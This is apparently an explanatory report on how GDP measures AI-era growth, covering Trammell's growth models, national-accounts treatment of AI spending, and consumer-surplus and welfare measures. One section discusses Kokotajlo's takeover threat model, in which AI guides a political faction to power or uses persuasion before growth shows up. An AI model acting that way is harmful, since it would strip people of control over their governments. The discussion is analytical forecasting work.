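Trammell still accepts that GDP and prosperity are strongly correlated across countries at one time, across good and bad years in one country, and across centuries. He doubts that this holds across possible technology paths, the different sets of inventions that a society might end up with. He argues that, of two possible futures for 2046, people today should often hope for the one in which GDP has grown more slowly.

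The first three correlations don't bear on this last one. Rich and poor countries today can buy mostly the same inventions, and GDP indicates how much each country can afford. Two possible futures can have different inventions. Nobody can observe the futures that didn't happen, so data can't settle the question as they can for countries.

Trammell gives two reasons why growth might be slower when there are more products. First, a society has a limited number of researchers, and the more products they have to improve, the more slowly each one improves. Some economists use this idea to explain why growth has not accelerated even though the number of researchers has risen enormously. Second, where producers learn by making things, they may learn slowly with new goods, because new goods start out expensive and producers make few of them. Either effect would make new goods grow more slowly than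 average and pull down total growth.

Neither effect necessarily outweighs the other. Output of semiconductors, a recent invention, has grown far faster than output of musical performances, which are ancient. A new good whose output grows faster than average raises measured growth, so how often GDP would rank futures in the wrong order depends on which kinds of goods people invent.

### When every good becomes free

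In another of Trammell's models, production of every good eventually becomes infinite, yet GDP grows at a steady rate forever. The model has a good n for every number from 0 upward, including fractions. Good n becomes free at time n. At any earlier time t, a worker can produce 1/(n − t) units of it, an amount that rises faster and faster and becomes infinite at time n.

In this model, people get at most one unit of satisfaction from each good. They take as much as they like of everything already free and spend all their money on goods that will be free within a year. When a good is i years from becoming free, people buy −ln(i) units of it. Half a year before it becomes free, its quantity is growing at about 290 percent a year. A hundredth of a year before, the rate is over 2,000 percent, but people then spend very little on it. Its falling share of spending exactly offsets its faster growth,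 and the same is true of every good, so real GDP grows at a constant 400 percent a year.

The 400 percent figure depends on the numbers Trammell chose, but the important result is that it never changes, even though people get an endless series of new goods in unlimited quantities. He compares the model to books. Anyone can already open unlimited free digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales*, so people spend their money on new books, which are still scarce.

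Ryo Horii's *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (2024) independently reaches a similar result. It models an economy that introduces a constant number of new goods in each period. Measured GDP in this economy can grow steadily even if the quantity, quality and variety of its output do not grow exponentially. This may help explain why growth in rich countries has been so stable. It also means that a smooth GDP curve is poor evidence that technology advances smoothly, as *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* argues.

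The models rely on each good having a life cycle in which people spend little on it when it is new, much more as it matures and little again once it is abundant. Some broad categories of goods have followed this pattern, but Trammell told Epoch AI that he had not yet measured it in detail. Without those measurements, nobody can say how much of past growth the models explain.

### Growth after full automation

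Similar effects could appear after machines take over all production. Trammell, in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025), describes an economy with one good, growing at 2 percent a year. Full automation arrives along with a second good, and productivity in both rises 30 percent a year for 14 years. People already have enough of the first good, so they put all the extra capacity into the second. After that, productivity in the first good doubles every year while productivity in the second stops growing. The first good gets one sixty-seventh of spending, so real GDP grows about 1.5 percent a year, more slowly than before automation. The example assumes, unusually, that people never tire of the second good and that nobody can improve its production any further. Trammell doubts that this effect alone would cancel the boost from automation.

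In the usual, much simpler forecast for a fully automated economy, as in Binder's calculation, growth depends on how fast robots can copy themselves and how much of their output the owners reinvest. Trammell notes that an octopus can produce about 250,000 offspring in a year, and he thinks well-designed machines could eventually do better. If tastes are homothetic, GDP would grow as fast as the robots. He treats this as a natural central case, with growth roughly a million to ten million times today's rate.

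His forecast is extremely wide. If machines automate everything, he gives a 50 percent chance that the peak growth rate will be between one and 12 orders of magnitude above today's. He also sees about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as beaches, historical artefacts or the human touch, permanently keeps growth below that range. A quarter of the automated futures also fall below it, so he gives even odds, 1/3 + (1/4 × 2/3) = 1/2, that growth never exceeds about ten times today's rate, or roughly 20 to 30 percent a year.

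An economy growing 30 percent a year would be 700 times larger after 25 years. Trammell points out that this gap is bigger than the one between bare subsistence and a middle-class life today, so nobody knows what people that rich would want to buy. He adds that banning people from renting out beaches or selling their own labour could restore explosive GDP growth, but it would leave them worse off, as a ban on quartets would.

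This forecast is compatible with the much lower baseline of Moll and Imas, which covers only the next 10 to 15 years, when automation is still spreading. Trammell describes a later peak and gives no date for it. Moll and Imas have also bet that growth in American GDP per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033.

### Whether AI could decide the future before GDP moves

For people worried about catastrophic risks from AI, the timing of growth may matter more than its size. In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, objected to the habit of dating AI's arrival by a jump in world GDP. He argued that the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, could easily come years before growth accelerates.

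He argues that growth would accelerate some time after AI acquires the skills to run much of the economy, and that a point of no return would come some time after it acquires the skills to cause one, for example by manipulating a government. The skills and the delays may both differ, so it would be a coincidence if the two events happened together.

AI's political effects might come before its effects on growth. To replace millions of workers, AI has to be cheaper than they are. A single system that cost a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to do that, but it might still guide a political faction to power. Companies would need years to design products, test them and build factories, while political and military takeovers can be quick (Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec empire in about two years). Kokotajlo also considered a cold war in which governments keep their best AI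 off the market, and AI-driven persuasion that leaves societies unable to agree on what is dangerous. He held all this with limited confidence and granted that growth could come first.

He also offered a historical precedent. By 1700 European empires ruled much of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, and this would have been hard to reverse. Yet world output was still close to its old trend, and industrial growth took off only in the following two centuries.

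Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose definition of a slow AI takeoff relied on GDP, disputed that reading. He argued that growth in Europe was already remarkable by 1700. Britain's population, a rough guide to output at the time, grew by an estimated 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500 and 0.39 percent a year over the next two centuries, both high rates by earlier standards. Kokotajlo conceded that GDP in the leading countries is a better signal than world GDP, and that the precedent supported him less than he had thought. Christiano also expected companies to develop AI products quickly enough to speed up the economy before much more dangerous systems existed. Kokotajlo was not persuaded and has continued to defend the main argument.

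Capabilities have since run well ahead of GDP, which fits part of the ordering Kokotajlo expected. Despite the explosion in AI capabilities that Moll and Imas describe, economists still put US trend growth at around 2 percent, according to Reuters' *US growth boosted by AI, but no sign of a turning point* (2026). Spending on data centres has propped up growth that would otherwise look weak, but that is an effect of building AI, not yet of using it. The gap between capabilities and GDP doesn't show that a point of no return is near, and people who expect new technology to spread slowly would have predicted the same figures.

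In a spring 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, about 80 percent of economists, AI experts, skilled forecasters and the general public alike thought the world at the end of 2030 would look much as it does now, as Pethokoukis (2026) reports in *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy*. They may well be right, but Trammell told Epoch AI that checking economic data for signs of explosive growth can be like forecasting the weather by looking out of the window to see if it is raining. He thinks the data would lag most if AI first improved itself through software and only later changed the physical economy.

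### GDP's record in the world as it has been

GDP has a much better record on the questions that governments usually ask. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made the case for it in 2026. Countries with higher real GDP per person tend to have longer life expectancy, more schooling, more leisure, higher reported life satisfaction and lower infant mortality. Regions within Europe show the same link with life expectancy. American metropolitan areas with higher GDP per person, adjusted for living costs, have more plentiful jobs and higher real incomes.

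Some of these links are partly built in. The Human Development Index, for instance, follows GDP closely in part because it includes income. Others could reflect good government, which helps countries become both rich and healthy. Still, higher incomes pay for hospitals, clean water and time off work, so they very likely have some effect. Cato also argues that GDP understates progress, whereas critics say it overstates it. It cites economist William Nordhaus's estimate that artificial light required about 300,000 times as much labour in early Babylonia as it does today, a fall that ordinary price indices largely miss.

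Cato's list of exceptions includes tax havens, oil states, and authoritarian governments that falsify their figures. Jones and Klenow (2010) found more ordinary exceptions in *Beyond GDP?*, which combined consumption, leisure, inequality and mortality into a single measure of welfare. This measure was highly correlated with GDP per person, but western Europe came out much closer to American living standards than it does by GDP, and Asia's emerging economies had caught up less.

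Cato's evidence doesn't address Trammell's argument, because it all comes from comparisons between places and periods in actual history. It does support using GDP where the range of goods barely changes. In an ordinary recession, people buy less of much the same things as the year before, so a 3 percent fall in GDP means roughly what it seems to mean. A finance ministry choosing between two tax reforms for the next few years can also rely on GDP fairly safely. A government deciding what kind of automated economy to build for 2050 can't, because its decision could change which goods exist.

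Trammell would use different measures for different purposes. Energy consumption could track how fast a civilisation is using up the universe's resources. To track how well off people are, he and Jones propose a method based on the value of a statistical life, which is inferred from how much people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death.

He still tentatively sees one use for real GDP, which is to track how fast the world feels as if it is changing. People notice changes in the things they care about, so if their spending is a fair guide to their attention, a spending-weighted average is roughly the right measure. The same change can also feel more or less dramatic depending on what came before it, so path dependence is not a flaw for this purpose.

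## How AI production appears in national accounts

National accounts are the linked tables from which statisticians calculate GDP, and none of them has a separate line for AI. Spending on AI falls under computers, software, construction and business services, mixed in with spending unrelated to AI. Economists therefore have to estimate AI's contribution to GDP indirectly, and their estimates range from almost none of recent American growth to almost all of it.

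### Where a dollar of AI spending goes

Statisticians calculate GDP by adding consumption, investment, government spending and exports, then subtracting imports. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) traces how AI enters each of these categories.

| A dollar spent on | Entry in the US accounts | Direct effect on US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| A server assembled in Mexico | Investment, and an equal import | None |
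| A data-centre building | Investment | Up to $1 |
| Computing time to train a new model | Investment in intellectual property | Up to $1 |
| A household's chatbot subscription | Consumption | Up to $1 |
| A US government department's AI use | Government consumption | Up to $1 |
| A foreign firm's use of a US data centre | Export | Up to $1 |
| A US company's chatbot subscriptions for staff | Intermediate input | None |
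| Nothing (free chatbot use) | No entry | None |

Buying a foreign server doesn't reduce American GDP, because statisticians count the server as investment and then subtract the same amount as an import. This matters a great deal for AI because Asian factories make most of the chips, and workers in Mexico, Vietnam and elsewhere assemble many of the servers. American companies such as Nvidia design the chips, and their earnings from foreign production should count as exports of services. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that statisticians may miss some of these earnings and so understate AI's contribution.

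AI services that a business buys from another business and uses up in production are intermediate inputs. Suppose a law firm sells $1,000 of advice and starts paying $100 for AI. The AI company's output rises by $100, but the law firm's value added (its sales minus its purchases from other businesses) falls by $100, so GDP stays the same. If the firm pays for the AI by dismissing a clerk who earned $100, GDP still doesn't change, but $100 of income moves from the clerk to the AI company. GDP rises only if the law firm sells more or the clerk starts producing something elsewhere.

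The law firm might instead cut its prices because AI has made the work cheaper. Its revenue then falls, and statisticians will record less output unless they notice the price cut. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, note that statisticians often infer the output of service industries from revenue, so such mistakes are likely.

American households still spend very little directly on AI. Knightley, in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, cites bank data showing that only 2 to 3 percent of them pay for AI tools, typically $20 to $30 a month. Across about 130 million households, that is roughly $1 billion a year in an economy of more than $30 trillion. Free use may be worth much more to people, but valuing it requires methods from outside the national accounts.

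Carpinelli and colleagues expect sales of AI services to catch up with investment soon. They calculate that a rack of 72 Nvidia chips costs about $4.5 million to install and $0.2 million a year to run, while cloud companies charge $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year to rent one out. At those prices a busy rack pays for itself within a year, so a year's sales could add about as much to GDP as the original investment. This assumes that most of the services go to final users, because GDP doesn't separately count services that American businesses buy for their own production. Nobody has data on how much goes to final users.

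### AI investment's share of US growth

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The estimate was revised up from 3.4 percent partly because of heavier spending on AI, as Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. But Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from growth as investment in computers and software added. Estimates of AI's contribution to growth in earlier periods vary widely. Gizmodo reports two for 2025, one by the Harvard economist Jason Furman and one by Goldman Sachs.

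| Period | Estimate by | Imports subtracted? | Share of growth from AI-related investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | Furman | No | 92% |
| First nine months of 2025 | Carpinelli and colleagues | Yes | About 20% |
| Whole of 2025 | Goldman Sachs | Yes | "Basically zero" |
| First quarter of 2026 | Soto and colleagues | Yes | About 35% |
| Year to second quarter of 2026 | Knightley | No | 50% |
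| Year to second quarter of 2026 | Knightley | Yes | 36% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Econbrowser | Yes | Roughly zero |

Imports explain much of the spread. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that AI-related investment contributed 0.75 percentage points to growth in the last quarter of 2025, but only 0.14 points after Soto and colleagues subtracted imports. The choice of categories also affects the estimates. Knightley's 50 percent covers all information processing equipment, including photocopiers and medical instruments. Counting only computers, related equipment and software gives 44 percent, and subtracting imports from that total gives 36 percent.

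Shares also become erratic when growth is weak. The latest data put growth in that last quarter of 2025 at 0.2 percent, so 0.75 points would be nearly four times the total. Revisions also make shares erratic. For the first quarter of 2026, Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* cites Soto and colleagues for a contribution of 0.63 points out of 1.6, or 39 percent. Axios reports 0.73 points out of 2.1, or 35 percent. Statisticians have since raised growth in that quarter to 2.5 percent.

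The result for the third quarter of 2026 may be unusually low. Companies rushed to import equipment before a 15 percent tariff on polysilicon products took effect on December 4, according to Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026). Inventories also rose sharply that quarter, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). If some of the imported equipment was still in warehouses, statisticians counted it as inventory, and subtracting those imports from spending on installed computers would make AI's contribution look too small.

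Knightley's conclusion that AI accounts for about a third of current growth is reasonable for the year to mid-2026, but it doesn't mean that growth would have been a third lower without AI. Other business investment was lower than a year earlier for six quarters in a row. Baker (2026) writes in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that builders in parts of the country can't find enough workers. AI projects have therefore probably displaced some others. But AI has also raised share prices, and shareholders spend some of their gains. Knightley puts this extra spending at about $144 billion a year, or 0.44 percent of GDP, based on a rough assumption that households spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar of wealth.

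Investment also adds to growth only while it is rising. If companies spent $800 billion on data centres every year, GDP would stay higher but the spending would stop adding to growth. Goldman Sachs expects the boost to fade in 2027, as 方 (2026) reports in *高盛估AI支出僅拉抬美GDP約0.1百分點 成長效益恐在2027年趨緩*.

### Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of AI output

All of these figures measure the cost of building AI. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) try to measure how much AI produces. They start with electricity use, because a chip of a given type draws a known amount of power. Suppose each chip needs one kilowatt, including cooling, and rents for $2 an hour. A data centre that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours then supplies 1,000 chip-hours of computing, worth $2,000.

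Based on the mix of chips in American data centres, Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the value of computing was $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. The physical amount of computing grew faster, by a factor of about 3.1 a year, because newer chips do more work per dollar. As a check, they also estimate global spending from chip sales, which grew by a factor of 3.9 in 2024 and 2.7 in 2025, so the two methods agree more closely for 2025.

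Next, to price AI services, they use data from OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models, on the cheapest model at each level of benchmark performance. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word. At a fixed level of performance, the price per token fell about 97 percent a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens each year. But answers also became 2.2 times longer each year, so a dollar bought about 16 times as many answers (35 divided by 2.2), and the price of an answer fell 94 percent a year.

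Korinek and McKelvey assume that companies devote half of all computing to serving users and half to training and research. Spending on each half therefore grew 2.4 times, and the growth in AI services is

2.4 × 16 ≈ 39

or about 3,800 percent a year. For training, they multiply the 3.1-fold growth in physical computing by a 2.8-fold gain from better algorithms, which gives 8.8. The average of 39 and 8.8 is about 24, so total AI output grew almost 2,300 percent a year. By comparison, official statisticians consider a quality-adjusted price fall of 20 to 30 percent a year exceptional.

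### AI as a separate economy

Korinek and McKelvey calculate an "AI GDP" for 2025 by imagining that every data centre and AI laboratory sits on an island. The island imports electricity and human labour and exports AI services to the human economy. Training counts as investment because it creates models that the island will use later. Chips also count as investment, but the island imports them, so the two entries cancel out in its GDP.

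| Component | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Training | 109.6 |
| AI services sold | 164.4 |
| Electricity | −11.9 |
| Labour for AI services | −11.0 |
| Data-centre labour | −0.4 |
| AI GDP | 250.7 |

Korinek and McKelvey estimate the companies' mark-up at 1.5, so the figure for services is 1.5 times the cost of the computing. They compare the total to the revenue of America's scheduled passenger airlines.

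Unlike ordinary GDP, this measure counts AI services that businesses buy, so it can show growth that would otherwise net out, but it doesn't show who receives the income. Most of the $251 billion is rent on chips, which goes to human shareholders and lenders and has to cover the cost of replacing the chips. A real island in that position would have a large GDP but almost no national income.

Adjusted for price changes, AI GDP grew about 2,600 percent a year, from $42 billion to $31 trillion in two years, measured in 2023 dollars. That is about what the American economy produced in 2025. Nobody would have paid $31 trillion for those services, just as nobody would pay the old price for the ocean of orange juice in Trammell's example.

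### Whether higher benchmark scores are worth more

The estimate of 39-fold growth treats an answer of given benchmark quality as the same product every year. Timothy Taylor objects on his blog, Conversable Economist, that such quality adjustments describe what producers supply and don't directly measure how much buyers value it. Someone who uses AI to summarise meetings gains much less from the thirty-ninth good summary than from the first. Korinek and McKelvey accept that the link between benchmarks and economic value is uncertain, and add that people often use powerful models for simple tasks.

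Their method can also understate progress. A new top level of performance enters their price index only a month after its launch, so they don't count the gain when a model first makes a task possible.

Korinek and McKelvey calculate that American growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if all the quality improvements had passed straight into final goods. They present these figures as an upper bound, and the true effect is probably far smaller. Soto and colleagues find that productivity trends have stayed fairly steady in industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI. Gains as large as the upper bound should have shown up first in the industries with high exposure.

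The estimate of 2,300 percent annual growth depends heavily on the assumption that half of computing goes to serving users, which rests on anecdotal evidence. If the share were 30 percent, total growth would be about 1,700 percent a year, and at 80 percent it would be about 3,200 percent. The estimate also depends on the averaging method. It weights growth by spending shares alone, while the square-root method used for apples and oranges would give about 1,750 percent. AI output grew extremely fast under all of these choices, but the exact percentage means little.

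The assumption that each type of chip rents for the same price every year is also weak. According to Baker, prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Better algorithms can keep lowering the price of a given AI answer while chips become more expensive, but the price will fall more slowly than it would if chip prices stayed constant.

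Korinek and McKelvey accept earlier findings that the internet value statisticians missed was too small to explain slow productivity growth, and they don't claim that mismeasured AI changes headline GDP much today. They expect AI to be different because the internet mostly helped people work, while AI may replace them. Buyers would then compare the price of AI with a worker's wage, its price might fall more slowly, and growth in AI output could add much more directly to GDP. This is plausible, but it depends on AI doing whole jobs, and current benchmark scores can't show when that will happen.

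### The 2025 System of National Accounts

The System of National Accounts (SNA) is the international rulebook for calculating GDP. The United Nations Statistical Commission adopted a new edition in March 2025 to replace the 2008 one. The 2008 edition already counted software, research and databases as investment, but it excluded most of the value of the information in the databases.

Under the new rules, data count as an asset if an organisation uses them in production for more than a year. Companies rarely sell their data, so statisticians will usually value the data by adding up the cost of collecting, organising and storing them. If a retailer pays its own staff $1 million to build a lasting set of customer records, that work will count as investment and add to GDP. GDP will therefore rise when a country adopts the rules, even if nobody produces anything more, so statisticians will have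 to revise earlier years to keep growth rates comparable.

AI gets its own entry within software, which will make investment in AI easier to track but won't show what that investment is worth. A model that a company builds for its own use enters the accounts at roughly what it cost, whether it transforms an industry or goes unused. Subscriptions that businesses use up in production remain intermediate inputs, and free use stays outside GDP. Statisticians still have to decide how to adjust AI prices for quality.

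The new SNA also gives more prominence to net domestic product, which is GDP minus the wear and obsolescence of capital. This is useful for measuring AI production because chips age quickly. If a company owns $100 billion of chips that last four years, it must spend $25 billion a year to keep the same stock. GDP includes that spending, but net domestic product doesn't.

Countries aim to adopt the rules around 2029 or 2030. The United States started counting research as investment under the 2008 edition only in 2013, and European Union countries only in 2014. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, want statistical agencies to start sooner by publishing "satellite accounts", separate tables that gather AI activity from many industries without changing headline GDP. They argue that governments need these tables to judge how quickly AI might erode taxes on wages, or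 how much a tax on AI would raise. Their argument doesn't depend on the 2,300 percent figure, since spending and computing capacity are easier to measure than quality.

### Output and household income

Even national accounts that measured AI production perfectly would not show whether households were better off. The income counted in GDP may go to workers or to the owners of capital. If output rises from $100 to $110 and labour's share falls from 60 percent to 54.5 percent, workers receive about $60 both times and owners receive the entire gain.

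The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues comes close to this. GDP is up 32 percent and labour's share is down to 45 percent. If that share would otherwise have stayed at 60 percent, workers as a group receive $59.40 (1.32 × $45) for every $60 they would have earned without AI.

Labour's share of income in American business fell from 63.3 percent in 2000 to 59.1 percent in 2022, according to official figures in *GAGI* (Kandasamy, 2026). In high-income countries, productivity rose 29 percent between 1999 and 2024, while real wages rose 15 percent. Most of this happened before generative AI. Labour's share can also fall when capital wears out faster, because money set aside to replace old computers counts as capital income in GDP even though it makes no one richer.

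Households also own capital through shares and pensions, but very unequally. Knightley cites Federal Reserve data showing that the top fifth of American households by income hold 72 percent of the country's wealth, while the bottom 60 percent hold 15 percent. If AI shifts income from wages to profits, the typical household may gain little from growth.

Median household income, the income of the household in the middle, shows this more directly. By Kandasamy's figures, it grew 1.7 percent a year in real terms in the United States between 2010 and 2024, or 27 percent in total, compared with 2.4 percent a year, or 39 percent in total, for the top 5 percent. However, the median appears only once a year, well after GDP, and misses changes among households far from the middle.

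### A Gini-adjusted GDP for the G7

Kandasamy proposes combining growth and inequality in one index, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has it all. The economist Amartya Sen suggested in 1976 multiplying average income by one minus the Gini. With an average income of $80,000 and a Gini of 0.4, for example, the adjusted figure is $48,000.

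Kandasamy multiplies real GDP per person by one minus the Gini coefficient, divides by consumer prices, and scales the result so that 2010 equals 1. In every G7 country, this index stays below GDP per person from 2010 to 2026, and the gap widens after 2022. The gap is largest in the United States. Kandasamy notes that the widening coincides with the spread of generative AI but doesn't claim that AI caused it.

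Most of the gap comes from a flaw in the formula. Real GDP already excludes price changes, so dividing it by consumer prices removes inflation a second time. Kandasamy correctly replies that households buy different goods from those a country produces, but that would be a reason to divide GDP at current prices, not real GDP, by consumer prices. He has not yet calculated that version and expects the difference to be small.

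In the American figures, inflation lowers the index much more than inequality does. The Gini rose from 40.0 to 41.8 on a scale of 100, which lowers the index by only 3 percent. Consumer prices rose about 44 percent between 2010 and 2024, which lowers it by roughly 30 percent. With those changes, a country whose real GDP per person had grown 25 percent would score 1.25 × 0.97 / 1.44 = 0.84, an apparent decline. Real GDP is already adjusted for inflation, and without the second adjustment the country would score 1.21. The surge in prices after 2021 would also have widened the gap between real GDP and the index in every G7 country, even without generative AI.

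## Putting a money value on welfare that GDP leaves out

Median income measures the money that reaches the typical household, but not what that household gains from things that have no price, such as a free chatbot, a shorter working week or a longer life. Economists have tried to value these gains in money. The most modest approach adds the value of free goods to GDP, one good at a time. A broader one combines consumption with leisure, life expectancy and inequality. The most ambitious approach estimates how good people's whole lives are from what they will pay to avoid dying.

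### What people would accept to give up a good

Consumer surplus is the value people get from a good beyond what they pay for it, and it can rise while GDP falls. A family that once paid $1,000 for a printed encyclopaedia can now read Wikipedia for free. GDP no longer includes the sale, but the family keeps its $1,000 and probably looks up more. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, 2025) gives photography as another example. People took 80 billion photos in 2000, at about 50 cents each, and 1.6 trillion in 2021, at almost no cost. Annual sales of digital cameras fell from 121 million in 2010 to 8 million in 2023.

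GDP-B (the B stands for benefits) adds the gains from free goods to market income. For each good, researchers estimate how much money people would need to be as well off without it. In an early test, they asked Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to leave the site for a month, and made some of the answers binding. The median user wanted about $38. Including Facebook raised estimated US growth between 2003 and 2017 from 1.83 to 1.87 percent a year.

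Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, applied the idea to chatbots. They surveyed 1,500 American users of generative AI in July 2025 and 2,000 in March 2026, and kept 1,491 and 1,908 after checking the data. They asked each person to say yes or no to one offer of money for giving up all AI tools for a month, starting the next day. A computer picked the sum at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. They then fitted a curve to the share of people who refused at each amount. The median value is the offer that half would accept, and the mean is the area under the curve.

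| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median value per user, dollars a month | 3.39 | 11.48 |
| Mean value per user, dollars a month | 98.00 | 124.50 |
| Users, millions | 98.8 | 115.3 |
| Consumer surplus, billions of dollars a year | 116.2 | 172.3 |

The last row multiplies the mean by the number of users and by 12 months. By July 2026 the total had reached $183 billion, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*. The average value per user had fallen slightly since March, so all of the growth came from new users. By comparison, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a forecast that consumers worldwide would spend $14.2 billion on these tools in 2025. Collis and Brynjolfsson earlier estimated the American surplus at $97 billion in 2024, compared with about $7 billion of revenue (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI*, 2025).

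The gap between surplus and revenue depends almost entirely on a minority of users who value AI highly. If every user in March 2026 had valued AI at the median, the total would have been about $16 billion, close to the revenue figure. The $172 billion total also depends heavily on the researchers' $500 limit. Twelve percent of respondents refused $500, but the calculation values nobody's access at more than that. Extending the same curve to $1,000 would raise the mean to about $200 and the total to about $280 billion. With no limit, the curve gives no finite average, because the share of people who refuse falls too slowly as offers rise.

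Other results from the same research group suggest that the answers are unstable. In a survey of 502 people in December 2024, the median value of all AI tools together was 52 cents a month. In the group's much larger survey in December 2024 and March 2025, the preliminary median for ChatGPT alone was $25. ChatGPT is one of those tools, so it can't be worth about 50 times as much as all of them together. Differences in the samples or survey design may explain the gap, but they would have to be large. Comparisons between surveys that use the same question and method are more reliable, because similar biases probably affect each one.

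Nobody in the AI surveys had to give anything up, so respondents may have exaggerated how much money they would want. However, when researchers made the Facebook offers real, people asked for more than they did in hypothetical surveys, so the AI figures could be too high or too low. Economists usually define consumer surplus by what people would pay, and a survey that asked about that would probably produce a smaller total, because people generally demand more to part with something than they would pay to get it.

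Some of the surplus may already be in GDP, because almost half of the respondents used AI for work. A freelance translator who finishes twice as many jobs with a chatbot would want a lot of money to give it up, but GDP already includes her extra sales. Some people may also want a large payment because they find it hard to stop using AI. Brynjolfsson cites research that attributes 31 percent of social media use to a lack of self-control. Making a chatbot more habit-forming would raise the measured surplus without helping anyone.

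Adding up the values of individual goods can also understate their total value. Someone might want $5 a month to give up either of two map apps, because they could still use the other, but $50 to give up both. The GDP-B team therefore asks about whole categories, and gets a total of $900 a month for 24 kinds of digital goods, about 18 percent of average American income. This total doesn't yet account for overlap between categories, such as social media and news. GDP-B is still useful evidence that free AI has substantial value and that this value has grown, but its estimates aren't precise enough to adjust GDP to the nearest tenth of a percent.

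### Consumption, leisure, length of life and inequality

Even a complete list of goods would leave out how long people live to enjoy them. Jones and Klenow, in the version of their study published in 2016, imagine someone who is about to be born in either France or the United States and doesn't know whether they will be rich or poor, or how long they will live. They then ask what fraction of American consumption, λ, would make life in the United States exactly as attractive to this person as life in France. In the simplest version,

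ln λ = ln(c_F / c_US) + [v(l_F) − v(l_US)] − ½(σ²_F − σ²_US) + u_F × (e_F − e_US) / e_US

The first term compares average consumption, c, and the second compares the value of leisure, v(l). The third subtracts for inequality, measured by σ², the variance of the logarithm of consumption. An extra $10,000 matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, so someone who could end up as either would prefer the more equal country if the averages were the same. The last term multiplies the difference in life expectancy, e, by the value of a year of French life, u_F. Jones and Klenow set that value to match American estimates of the value of a statistical life.

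In 2005 French GDP per person was 67 percent of the American level, and consumption per person was 60 percent. But life expectancy was 80 years in France and 77 in the United States. The French also worked less, at 535 hours a year per person compared with 877 for Americans, counting children and pensioners. France was also more equal. Counting the three extra years of life raises France from 60 to about 70 percent of the American level, and adding leisure and equality brings it to 92 percent.

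Across the 13 countries that Jones and Klenow studied in most detail, this measure had a 0.98 correlation with GDP per person, although the two typically differed by about 35 percent. The correlation is still high because incomes in rich countries are many times those in poor ones, so a 35 percent difference barely affects the overall pattern. GDP per person is therefore good enough to distinguish living standards in Malawi from those in France, but not to determine whether Americans live better than the French.

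The results also depend on what economists count. In later work, Adhami, Bils, Jones and Klenow also treat additional people as a gain, valuing a 1 percent increase in population nearly as much as a 3 percent increase in consumption per person. By this measure, welfare in the average country has grown more than 6 percent a year since 1960, while consumption per person has grown 2 percent. Mexico and South Africa move up the rankings, and China, Germany and Japan drop sharply.

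The main weakness of the 2016 measure for an economy transformed by AI is that it assumes fixed tastes and relies on official real consumption figures. If AI produces entirely new goods, those figures can be misleading in the same way as real GDP.

### Inferring utility from the value of a statistical life

Trammell and Jones try to avoid measuring consumption at all. One of their examples is the banker Nathan Rothschild, perhaps the richest man in the world, who died of an infection in 1836. He could have bought almost unlimited quantities of everything on sale, but antibiotics didn't exist yet. A measure based on how much he consumed would miss how much a poorer person gains today from goods invented since.

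One method for valuing welfare that GDP leaves out starts from the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the money people give up for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. In an example from Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that kills one more worker in 10,000, so the VSL is $1,000 / 0.0001 = $10 million.

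Suppose a worker expects utility W from the rest of her life, on a scale where death is zero. Cutting her risk of death by one in 10,000 is worth W / 10,000 to her. If an extra dollar of spending gives her utility m, she will pay up to W / (10,000 × m) dollars for the cut. Dividing this by one in 10,000 gives

VSL = W / m, and therefore W = VSL × m

When one quantity is the product of two others, its growth rate is roughly the sum of theirs, so

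growth of W = growth of VSL + growth of m

Nobody can observe m directly, but people's saving reveals how fast it changes. The worker can spend a dollar today, or save it at interest rate i and spend 1 + i dollars next year. She also cares slightly less about next year than about today, at a rate ρ called time preference. If she is saving the amount that suits her best, the last dollar she saves is worth the same to her either way:

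m today = m next year × (1 + i) / (1 + ρ)

It follows that m grows at a rate of about ρ − i. (She might die before next year, but Trammell and Jones assume that annuities pay savers enough extra to compensate for that risk.) Putting the pieces together,

growth of lifetime utility = growth of VSL + time preference − interest rate

The formula uses ordinary dollars and needs no price index, so it avoids the path dependence of real GDP. If all prices and wages double, the VSL doubles too, but each dollar is worth half as much, so W stays the same. The formula also covers anything that people value in being alive, including clean air, freedom and inventions that statisticians have not priced.

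### The American figures since 1940

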